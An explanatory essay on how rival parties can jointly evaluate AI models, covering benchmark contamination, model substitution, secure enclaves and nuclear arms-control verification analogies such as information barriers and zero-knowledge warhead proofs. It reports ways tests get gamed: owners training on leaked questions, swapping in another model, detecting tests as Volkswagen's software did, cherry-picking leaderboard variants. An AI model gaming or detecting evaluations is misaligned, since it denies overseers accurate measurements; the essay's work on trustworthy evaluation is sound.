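# Joint evaluation of AI systems by parties that do not trust each other

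## What a joint test has to establish, and for whom

In a joint evaluation, parties with opposed interests share the work of designing, running or checking a test of an AI system. The parties may be competing laboratories, rival governments, or a company and a campaign group that watches it. They may all want to know, for instance, whether a system could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. But the company that owns the system would like a reassuring answer and its rivals might prefer an alarming one, so no party accepts a result that another produced alone.

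A model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training, and whoever copies them has the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The fingerprint changes if the file does, so two people can confirm they hold the same file without showing it to each other. A digital signature is a number that someone calculates from a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. The model owner is the company or state that holds the weights, and the evaluator is the party that brings the test and wants a result it can rely on.

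Suppose an evaluator wants to run a secret benchmark on a closed model, one whose weights the owner has not published. The evaluator can send its questions through the owner's interface, but then they arrive on the owner's computers in readable form. Or the owner can send the weights, but then the evaluator has the model. Owners rarely do this. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received the readable weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, to protect a benchmark. So the evaluator usually sends its questions, and the owner promises not to retain them.

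The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing abstract reasoning, relies on such promises. It requires every company it tests to agree to retain no data, but still calls the hidden tasks it sends out "Semi-Private" because some may leak over time. In June 2026 it declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on condition that it would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic kept the data for security reasons, saying it had seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models", in an announcement quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. That September it relaxed the rule for eligible customers. ARC Prize has since put Fable-class models at around 20 percent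 on its newest puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. While the rule stood, the verified tests could not go ahead unless Anthropic waived it or ARC Prize accepted it.

### What each side protects

The owner of a model wants to keep its weights and design secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars, which a thief who copies the weights avoids. Governments also worry about theft, because a stolen model comes without its owner's controls on misuse. A competitor would gain from learning the design alone, since by one estimate the paper cites, better designs halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months.

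Evaluators fear contamination, in which test questions end up in the data the owner uses to train a later model, and that model can then recite answers instead of working them out. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately contaminated dozens of small models. They trained the models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored close to the uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero because the models had memorised solutions.

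Even a single copy of the test in the training data had a detectable effect on a finer measure, the model's "loss" on the test, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the correct solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that training on clean text could reach with any amount of computing power. Almost all the models that had been trained on one copy of the test had a loss below that estimate. But the estimate was extrapolated from models with at most 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and further training on fresh text diluted the effect in the same experiments. The results therefore don't show how many points a leaked benchmark would add to a frontier model's score.

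OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows that frontier models do memorise tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from public code repositories. Every frontier model that OpenAI's staff tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text. However, these problems were public from the start, and Schaeffer and colleagues planted theirs. Both cases show what exposure does to a score, but neither shows an owner training on questions that an evaluator sent in confidence. An outside evaluator has no good way to find out whether exposure has happened.

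### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues define the standoff formally. Let P(M) be the information that the model owner M wants to keep from the evaluator E, and let R(E) be the information that E requires from M to evaluate the model. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Similarly, P(E) is the information that E wants to keep from M, and R(M) is the information that M requires from E. A mutual privacy problem exists when P(M) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(M) are both nonempty, that is, when each side needs something the other wants to hide. "Information" here includes file access as well as assurances, such as an assurance that the model supplied is the one on sale.

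Evaluators need much of what owners hide. An evaluator may want the training data, to tell reasoning from recall, or a version of the model without its safeguards, to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability. The overlap between what evaluators hide and what owners need is less obvious, because an owner doesn't need to read the questions as such. It needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and protecting any secrets it receives, and owners usually get that assurance by watching the evaluator. Anthropic's retention rule fits this pattern. If the owner could get its assurance without watching, this second overlap would disappear.

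Some will doubt that the evaluator's secrecy is worth protecting, because a test that only its author has seen may be a bad one, and outsiders cannot criticise it. Owners can also improve a test if they know about it. After the evaluation group ARC, now called METR, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had they known the approach in advance. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could vouch for the quality of secret tests, and that owners can help by telling evaluators more about the model. That seems right but only partly meets the objection, because hiding a test to prevent gaming also makes it harder for others to correct.

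### The incorruptible go-between

Cryptographers have looked for procedures that do the job of a third person whom both sides trust completely, since no such person is available. That person would take the model from the owner and the test from the evaluator, run the test on the model, announce the score and destroy everything.

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the problem with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. In his solution, Alice has i millions and Bob has j, both whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice has published a key that anyone can use to scramble a number, but only she can unscramble the result. Bob picks a random number x, scrambles it with Alice's key, subtracts j − 1 and sends her the difference. Alice unscrambles that number and each of the nine that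 follow it. The j-th of her ten results is x, but she cannot tell which one that is. She divides each result by a prime number and keeps the remainders. She then adds 1 to every remainder after the first i and sends Bob the list along with the prime. If the j-th entry equals the remainder when Bob divides x by the prime, Alice is at least as rich as he is. If it is 1 higher, he is richer. Bob then tells her the answer.

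Bob could also tell Alice the opposite of the true result. Yao raised this problem himself, and it shows the difference between snooping and cheating. A party that snoops follows every step of the procedure and afterwards tries to learn more from the numbers it received, while a party that cheats departs from the steps. In a model test, a snooping owner runs exactly what it agreed to run but secretly keeps the questions, and a cheating owner runs something else and reports a made-up score. Yao proved that, with suitable procedures, snooping gains almost nothing within any feasible amount of computation, and the chance of cheating undetected can be made as small as the parties like.

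No procedure can stop Alice from acting throughout as if she had a different fortune. Even a perfect go-between could only compare the figures he received. A model owner can likewise submit a model other than the one it sells. So a perfect go-between, human or mathematical, would guarantee only that the test ran properly and that the parties' secrets were kept.

### Three kinds of rivals

Competing laboratories know the most about testing models, and so also about rigging a test. A laboratory under test could train its model to do well on questions it has seen, or submit a version tuned for the test. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it would not need to detect the test, because developers usually know when one is taking place and keep control of the system. A laboratory doing the testing could use its access to study a competitor's design. Even the probabilities that a model assigns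 to each possible next word, which evaluators want for sound statistical reasons, can reveal some of the model's internal dimensions. However, laboratories have engineers who can read each other's test code, and they can rerun a test on any model a rival sells, though they normally cannot inspect a rival's data centre.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine the United States and China checking each other's compliance with a treaty, and they expect well-resourced governments to try to subvert the checks. They doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against such an opponent. But governments can agree to admit inspectors and cameras, allow staff interviews, and set up whistleblower programmes. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical devices that nobody has built yet.

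Civil society groups are in the weakest position because they depend on the firm or the law for access to anything beyond what a product does in public. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 trial in which outside researchers examined whether the video platform Dailymotion was disproportionately amplifying sexually suggestive videos and found that it was not. But the company had reviewed the question and the code before letting the study run, and in the trials the paper describes, the owner could refuse any question. A firm could also delete records, swap the audited model for another or, where testing is voluntary, withdraw if it dislikes the terms. A campaign group has less opportunity to cheat, though it could leak what it learned or publish only the damaging findings.

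### The argument

What would have to be true for all these parties to rely on one result? The argument has five premises.

1. Faithful run: the test that the parties agreed on ran unaltered, and the reported result is the one it produced.
2. Secrecy: nobody learned more than the result.
3. Identity: the model tested is the model that matters, usually the one in use.
4. Validity: the test measures the property that the parties care about.
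5. Independence: someone who is able to expose a false or partial result would do so.

Therefore, every party may rely on the result without trusting any other party.

The parties may still have to trust something. For example, a secure enclave, a part of a computer that hardware encryption closes off from the machine's own operator, protects them only if the operator and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire. Secrecy belongs on the list, even though a score can be true when the questions have leaked, because a party that has to risk its secrets to get the result is trusting the others with them, and because a leaked test cannot be reused.

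Each premise can fail while the other four hold. The faithful run premise, for example, can fail without anyone cheating. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions to a widely available scoring program, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, and it marked only about 70 percent of them correct. Because of a bug, the software did not apply the scoring rule its users thought they were applying, and earlier scores from the affected part of the program may be wrong.

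An owner can run the agreed test properly and still undermine its secrecy if the questions remain in its logs and end up in the training data for its next model. The next model's score is then inflated, even though the current model's score is correct. ARC Prize tries to limit the damage by releasing a new version of its puzzles roughly every year and by monitoring whether the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks is narrowing.

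A joint test has to establish which model produced the answers, as the testing of Claude Fable 5 shows. Anthropic's filters intercepted prompts on sensitive subjects, and in some set-ups an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. When the testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18 percent with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56 percent with each refusal counted as a failure. Both figures are accurate, but the higher one is partly a score for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software recorded the switch in a log, but an owner that wanted to hide a substitution would leave no such record.

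The standard example for validity, which Bucknall and colleagues also use, is the software Volkswagen installed to detect emissions tests. It inferred from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure whether a car was undergoing the official test. Outside the test, the emission controls underperformed. Testers could follow the official procedure exactly, on a genuine car, and still be misled about what that car emitted on the road.

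Even when every published number is true, independence fails if the people who know about the unpublished ones keep quiet. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that one frontier laboratory tried 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes, and then published the top scorer. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would be, on average, about two standard deviations above their true level. A reader who sees only that score cannot correct for the other 26. Someone at the laboratory or the leaderboard could disclose the missing scores, but they may have agreed not to, or may have gradually come to favour the company's interests.

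## How rival states have measured each other's weapons together

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited the yield of each underground test, or the energy released, to the equivalent of 150 kilotons of TNT, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were keeping to the limit, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Several senators objected that the United States could not measure Soviet tests with enough confidence.

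### The dispute over Soviet yields

American analysts measured Soviet nuclear tests from abroad with seismometers. They averaged the strength of the ground waves recorded at many stations to get a magnitude, M, and converted it into a yield in kilotons, q, with the formula M = A + B log q + bias correction. They had worked out the constants A and B from earlier American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

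In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine trace the trouble to the bias correction, which adjusted estimates of a bomb's yield for the rock under each test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. The Americans knew about the effect from their own 1965 test in Alaska, where the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

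In 1977 the scientific panel that advised the US Air Force's monitoring centre accepted that a correction was necessary, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, tests near the limit looked like violations, and from 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed neglected geology for what they called incorrect claims of Soviet cheating.

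Officials misread the random error too. Seismic estimates had an uncertainty of a "factor of 2", so if the true yield is 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates fall between 75 and 300. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a government that sets off 300 kilotons can't control the error, and it has less than a 1 in 40 chance of an estimate of 150 or lower and about the same chance of one above 600. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining different types of seismic wave. Combining Z independent methods that each have an uncertainty factor of K gives a factor of K^(1/√Z), so two methods with a factor of 2 give 1.6 and three give 1.5.

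The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder on the surface tracks how fast the cable shortens. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from that speed. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock.

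With CORRTEX, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifts an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The physicist Lamb notes that the method is also more intrusive than seismology. Because it needs a hole next to the bomb, it cannot detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that this limitation was part of its appeal to officials who opposed a complete test ban, since they could spend years negotiating over a technique that would be useless for policing one. A Pentagon official who had just left the administration said as much in 1988.

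Van der Vink and Paine favoured a complete ban, so their account of motives deserves some caution, but their technical argument has independent support. The Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress, concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to test their methods of measuring yield on real nuclear explosions. Foreign ministers George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would set off one device at its own test site, and teams from both would measure the yield there. The first explosion was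 in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both governments could also record the explosions from far away with seismic stations that the other side did not control.

In Nevada, the American CORRTEX cables gave yield estimates of about 155 and 163 kilotons. By the method the United States preferred, the test had exceeded the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The Soviet seismic stations, whose method American officials had dismissed as unreliable, gave an estimate of 140 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS reported the apparent violation with relish, and the State Department insisted that the test had conformed to the limit.

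The explosion probably stayed within the yield limit. The higher CORRTEX figure is only 1.16 times the seismic one, well within the factor of 1.3 that the administration had advertised, and a true yield slightly below the limit will often produce a reading slightly above it. The treaty's negotiators had also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because even a bomb's designers cannot predict its yield exactly.

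The US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion, even though the Soviet Union had given permission, so outsiders could not use that test to compare seismology with CORRTEX. A partial check became possible in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Instruments in Norway had recorded a type of seismic wave useful for estimating yield from four of the more recent tests, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. The sample was small and the yields were the Soviet Union's own figures, but seismic measurements made in another country had matched the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX.

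On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators then completed the verification rules, the Senate consented unanimously to the treaty on 25 September 1990, and it came into force that December. The James Martin Center credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance for the two countries' nuclear physicists to get to know each other. If he was right, the experiment worked partly by creating trust rather than by making it unnecessary.

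Even so, the set-up let both sides measure the same event with their own instruments without revealing how their bombs worked, as anyone planning a joint test would want. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group where Paine worked, had arranged joint monitoring before the governments did. Under a 1986 agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, it set up three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site. The next year, members of Congress proposed 12 official stations. The Soviet government seemed willing, but the White House refused. Van der Vink and Paine attributed the refusal to a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether a test ban was verifiable did not want one.

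### Measuring an object that the inspector may not see

Verifying a warhead in a crate is harder than measuring an explosion. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to confirm that the object going into the workshop is a real warhead. The plutonium or uranium inside gives off gamma rays and neutrons that a detector can pick up through the crate. But a full measurement would also reveal the amount and arrangement of the material, which might be enough to reconstruct the design. If the inspector comes from a country without nuclear weapons, showing her the data would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

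Since the early 1990s, engineers have tried to let inspectors check warheads without seeing secret data by using an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows only pass or fail. The state that owns the warhead, called the host, places the sealed crate containing it next to a radiation detector. The detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. A processor sorts the pulses by height to produce a spectrum characteristic of the material. It then checks the spectrum against a rule both sides have agreed on, switches on a green or red light, and erases the data.

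*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) compares two forms the rule can take. Under the attribute approach, the processor checks a few general properties, such as whether the crate contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. This requires no secret reference data, but a host that knows the thresholds also knows which dummies would pass. Under the template approach, the processor compares the spectrum with one from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This is much harder to fool, but the template is secret and someone has to store it.

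Both sides have to trust the device. In certification, the host confirms that it leaks nothing secret. In authentication, the inspector confirms that it works as designed and that its light reflects a real measurement. These checks correspond to the secrecy and faithful run premises in the argument about AI tests.

Steps that help the inspector trust the device tend to make it harder for the host to protect its secrets, and vice versa. An inspector who wants to authenticate the device wants to see the raw data, open the box after the measurement and take it home. The host has to forbid all of this, because the raw data are secret and traces may remain in the memory. The host would rather build the device, keep it under guard and let nobody else touch it. But as Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) points out, a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls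 the room can make the machine show a green light whenever it wants. Extra layers of protection make authentication harder because they give the inspector more parts to check.

### What two initiatives built

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked together in the Trilateral Initiative on devices that would let the agency verify material from weapons while it was still in secret shapes. American researchers built one that measured six attributes of the material with a gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined them. An inspector would have had to be satisfied that all five were trustworthy, including their processors and operating systems.

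According to a note in Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the initiative confirmed only that plutonium was present, that it had at least a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within limits. A lump of plutonium that met these criteria would pass even if it had never been part of a warhead. The initiative also left the authentication problem unsolved. Seventeen years after it ended, Kütt and Glaser knew of no information barrier that a host would allow near a classified object and that also gave the inspector high confidence in the result.

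The United Kingdom and Norway began working on joint weapons measurement in 2007, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had worked together on it. VERTIC, a nongovernmental organisation that specialises in verification, took part as an independent observer. According to the two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), they agreed on a single design for a measuring device and each built a prototype. A shared design gives an inspector something to compare a device with, but it can't show that a particular device follows the design, because the host normally keeps the device before an inspection. The designers therefore made the device modular. The host could swap any module at the inspector's request and hand over the old one for examination. After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed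 the data.

The countries tested the prototypes in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise with two invented states. Norway played Torland, which was dismantling an "Odin" bomb, and the United Kingdom played Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors followed the sealed containers through several days of dismantling, and both prototypes worked. However, the host supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and the inspectors did not authenticate any of it, which would have been the hardest part.

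A second exercise in December 2010 went less smoothly. This time the British hosted, at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, and were instructed to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts would not provide building plans or explain how the containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors could not tell whether someone might divert material by another route, or whether the host could fool the detector. They left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantling.

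The device improved, and in 2012 the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, where it checked whether the ratio of two isotopes was above a threshold. But by 2015 the two governments still called it a research tool and had not worked out how to interpret its result for an unknown object outside a laboratory. They had also run into what participants called the initialization problem, which is that an inspector needs some way to know that the object entering the system is what the host says it is. This is the same identity premise as before, and the barrier cannot help verify it.

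The governments also warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in those hosts for confidence in the process. They followed researchers at King's College London in treating confidence as a judgement based on evidence and trust as a belief about someone's motives. In their view, good verification has to produce high confidence whatever the level of trust.

### Choosing a device at random

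The conflict between certification and authentication is easier to handle if the host supplies several identical devices. Shortly before the measurement, the inspector picks one at random for the host to use on the warhead. She takes the others home and dismantles them. The host has no reason to object, because those devices have never been near anything secret and the one used on the warhead stays behind.

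Suppose the host supplies two devices, one of them rigged to show green every time, and the inspector randomly chooses one to take home and examine. Half the time she takes the rigged one and catches the host; otherwise the host uses it and gets away with it. If the host rigs both, she is certain to catch it. With ten devices, if she takes home all but the one used, the host's best plan is still to rig just one, and it gets away with this one time in ten. If she can examine only one device, a larger supply helps her much less, because the host's best plan is then to rig about half of them.

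| Devices supplied | Host gets away with it if the inspector examines all the unused ones | Host gets away with it if she examines only one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |

These figures assume that an examination always finds the rigging. If examiners would spot a rigged device only one time in ten, a host that supplies ten devices does about as well as it can by rigging all of them, and it escapes detection in all nine examinations 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹). If examiners cannot find the rigging at all, choosing devices at random achieves nothing. The method depends on the inspector's ability to understand the device, and a modern chip is very hard to understand.

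### Proving a match without measuring the secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers invented such proofs for mathematical statements, and Glaser and colleagues adapted the idea to warheads. In their illustration, Alice has two small bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that both hold the same number without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a new large random number and pours that many marbles into each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals.

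If the totals are equal, the two bags almost certainly held the same number of marbles. Bob has learned next to nothing else about the bags, because he doesn't know how many marbles were in the buckets to begin with. To hide an extra marble in one bag, Alice would need a pair of buckets that differ by one in the other direction. She can prepare such a pair, but there is only a one in ten chance that Bob will leave it uncounted.

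*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, Nature, 2014) describes a way to use neutrons to check that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. A neutron beam passes through the object and strikes a row of detectors behind it. Fewer neutrons get through where the object is dense, so the counts form a picture of the inside. To hide that picture, the host secretly loads each detector before the inspection with an agreed total minus the count it expects from a genuine warhead. If the agreed total is 1,200 and a genuine warhead would add 700 at a certain spot, the host loads that detector with 500. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,200, so the inspector can't see the warhead's structure in the counts.

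The inspector also learns nothing from the random scatter in the numbers. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. The readings therefore have the same distribution as they would if no object had been there, and the inspector could have generated such numbers without the measurement.

A host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to match a dummy. To guard against this, the host prepares one set of detectors for each object, including a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes with which object. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) gives the host's chance of escaping detection. Let n be the number of objects, including the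 reference, and β the chance that a mismatched set passes because of noise. The host's best plan is to make all the other objects dummies and load all but one of the sets to match them. The host escapes if the one honest set is assigned to the reference, with probability 1/n, or if noise hides the mismatch. The total probability is at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n), which is 0.19 for ten objects and β = 0.1.

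The inspector can lower that figure by repeating the test. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five, using one reference and one test object. If noise never hides a mismatch, the exact chance of catching a host that cheats in all five rounds is 1 − 1/32, or about 97 percent.

Philippe and colleagues then built a small version whose detectors had no electronics. The detectors were seven glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a black hood stood in for the warhead. When the pattern of cubes matched, the counts were statistically indistinguishable from equal counts across the tubes (p = 0.47). When the researchers reversed the pattern left to right, or added or removed a steel cube, the mismatch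 was unmistakable. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A valid object would produce a deviation that large about 13 times in a thousand, and the researchers suggested repeating the test or tightening the criterion in such cases. They tested only one orientation and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

The best criticism of the scheme comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that the method shows only that the objects are alike, so if the host presented a set of identical empty containers, they would all match. The inspector therefore needs a genuine warhead for reference at every inspection and has to keep track of it between inspections. Taking one from a deployed missile would help, but somebody would still have to confirm that it is genuine.

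A failed test also leaks secrets, because the uneven counts reveal part of what the host loaded. A genuine warhead that was slightly misaligned would cause the same leak, and if the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would read the entire secret pattern. The protection therefore works only if the host is honest and nothing goes wrong. The risk of a leak somewhat deters cheating, but it also gives honest hosts a reason to refuse the test.

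Marleau and colleagues at Sandia also noted that a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who took part, which matters for any joint test with an outside audience. That person could have invented the record of the exchange, so it can't convince anyone else. Cryptographers regard this as a virtue, but in arms control it is a drawback, because other countries may want to know that the host and the inspector didn't fake the result together. The group still argued that letting the inspector choose detectors and objects at the last minute would be valuable with almost any measuring technique.

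Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues later proposed a different interactive proof in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. But such systems still often depend on specialised hardware and limited one-time measurements, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

### Processors from before the dispute

Kütt and Glaser went back to the electronic information barrier and tried to make it simple enough to trust. They built one around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s. Their main argument is that nobody designing a chip for home computers and arcade games at that time had any reason to hide a switch in it that would defeat a warhead inspection run decades later on software that did not yet exist.

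The chip is also simple enough that an inspector could in principle compare every transistor with the known design. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and enthusiasts have photographed it and reconstructed the whole circuit.

The old computer was powerful enough to sort about 262,000 gamma rays into 12 broad energy ranges and compare them with a stored template in two to three minutes. The results from 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source did not overlap with those from 150 measurements of the same source with a little caesium-137 added.

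Using an old chip design does not rule out tampering, because manufacturers still make the 6502 and a host could commission a rigged copy and put it in an old case. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for ways to detect this, perhaps with X-ray microscopy or by confirming the chip's age. They also had to add two new circuit boards, one to supply high voltage to the detector and one to digitise its pulses, and an inspector would have to check those as well. Someone also still has to store the template, which is secret. The old processor still helps, because it shrinks the part of the device that neither side can easily inspect.

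### How far the comparison with AI goes

A model owner is in much the same position as the host of a warhead inspection. It wants to be sure that the test equipment leaks nothing, while the evaluator wants to be sure that the results are real. Random choice would carry over well, since the owner could offer ten identical servers and let the evaluator pick. Some things are even easier with software. A hash shows whether two files are identical, whereas two warheads of the same type are only roughly alike. Calculations are also usually easy to repeat, while a neutron measurement can take hours each time. Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models are purely mathematical, so they don't require aligning an object with a neutron beam.

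A warhead inspection has to protect only one secret, the warhead's design, because both sides know the rule that decides whether the warhead passes. In a test of an AI model, the evaluator often wants to hide the questions as well, so the equipment has to keep each party's secrets from the other. The test also needs far more computing power. An Apple IIe can compare 12 numbers with a template, but it cannot run a frontier model. The chips that can are among the most complicated objects ever made, and none date from the 1970s, before anyone had a reason to tamper with them for an inspection.

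Model weights are also easy to copy. Inspectors can seal a warhead in a container, watch the door and know that the same warhead is still inside the next morning. When the host dismantles it, there is one warhead fewer. But sealing a server that holds a model doesn't rule out copies elsewhere, and those copies may survive if the server is destroyed. Proposals for AI treaties therefore add other layers of verification, such as inspections of data centres and protection for whistleblowers.

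A reference warhead can serve as a standard for as long as its type stays in service. But a company can change an AI model and the instructions and filters around it every week, so an evaluation from last month may apply to a version that people no longer use.

The biggest difference between nuclear tests and AI evaluations is in what they measure. The Americans and Soviets argued over whether a bomb had released 140 kilotons or 163, but they agreed on what a kiloton was, and they could calibrate one method against another on explosions of known yield. Evaluators have no comparable unit for a model's ability to help an amateur make a virus. If two tests of that ability disagree, there is no case with a known answer that would show which test is wrong.

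## How a secure enclave runs a test that neither side can see or change

A secure enclave can do for a test of an AI model what an information barrier does for a warhead inspection, although engineers designed enclaves for a simpler problem. A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company has to put its patients' records on them. The company's staff could read the records, or run a different program from the one the hospital requested and send back made-up results. Trask and colleagues explain that with an enclave, the company could do either only by conspiring with the chip's manufacturer.

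### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how enclaves work on AMD's processors. Intel's follow the same principles.

AMD burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture, and no software can read them. The chip calculates a private signing key from these numbers and the version of its firmware, the low-level software that AMD supplies. The calculation is one-way, so someone who stole the key for an old, flawed firmware version could not work out the key for the next version.

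A signature is only useful if people know whose key made it. AMD therefore issues a certificate for each chip, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a genuine AMD processor. AMD signs the certificate with a key for that family of processors, and it signs the family key with a root key kept in secure hardware. Anyone who checks a chip's signature follows these signatures back to the root key. Checkers should keep their own copy of AMD's public root key, because an attacker who got them to accept a fake one could certify fake chips.

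On AMD's processors, an enclave is a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When the virtual machine starts, a small separate processor on the chip generates a random encryption key for it. The chip uses this key to encrypt everything the virtual machine writes to memory before the data leaves the chip, and the key itself never leaves. The operator still decides when the virtual machine runs and where its data is stored, but sees only encrypted data.

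Encryption alone would not prevent tampering, because an operator could save an encrypted piece of memory and put it back later without knowing what it contained. The hardware therefore also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each piece of memory, and checks the table whenever a program uses that memory. The operator can still switch the machine off.

So far the data are hidden, but nobody outside knows which program is running. To establish that, the chip calculates a running hash as it loads the starting software, one page of memory at a time:

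hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, H(pₙ), aₙ, tₙ)

H is the hash function, pₙ is the content of page n, aₙ is its address and tₙ is its type and access permissions. Since each value depends on the one before, the final hash changes if anyone alters a single byte or loads the same pages in a different order. But this hash covers only the software present at launch. In the design Trask and colleagues describe, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program.

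The enclave can then request an attestation, a report of about a kilobyte that the chip signs with its private key. The report contains the launch hash, the firmware version, a flag that shows whether debugging is on (it must be off in a real test), and 64 bytes that the enclave's own software fills in to prevent two kinds of fraud.

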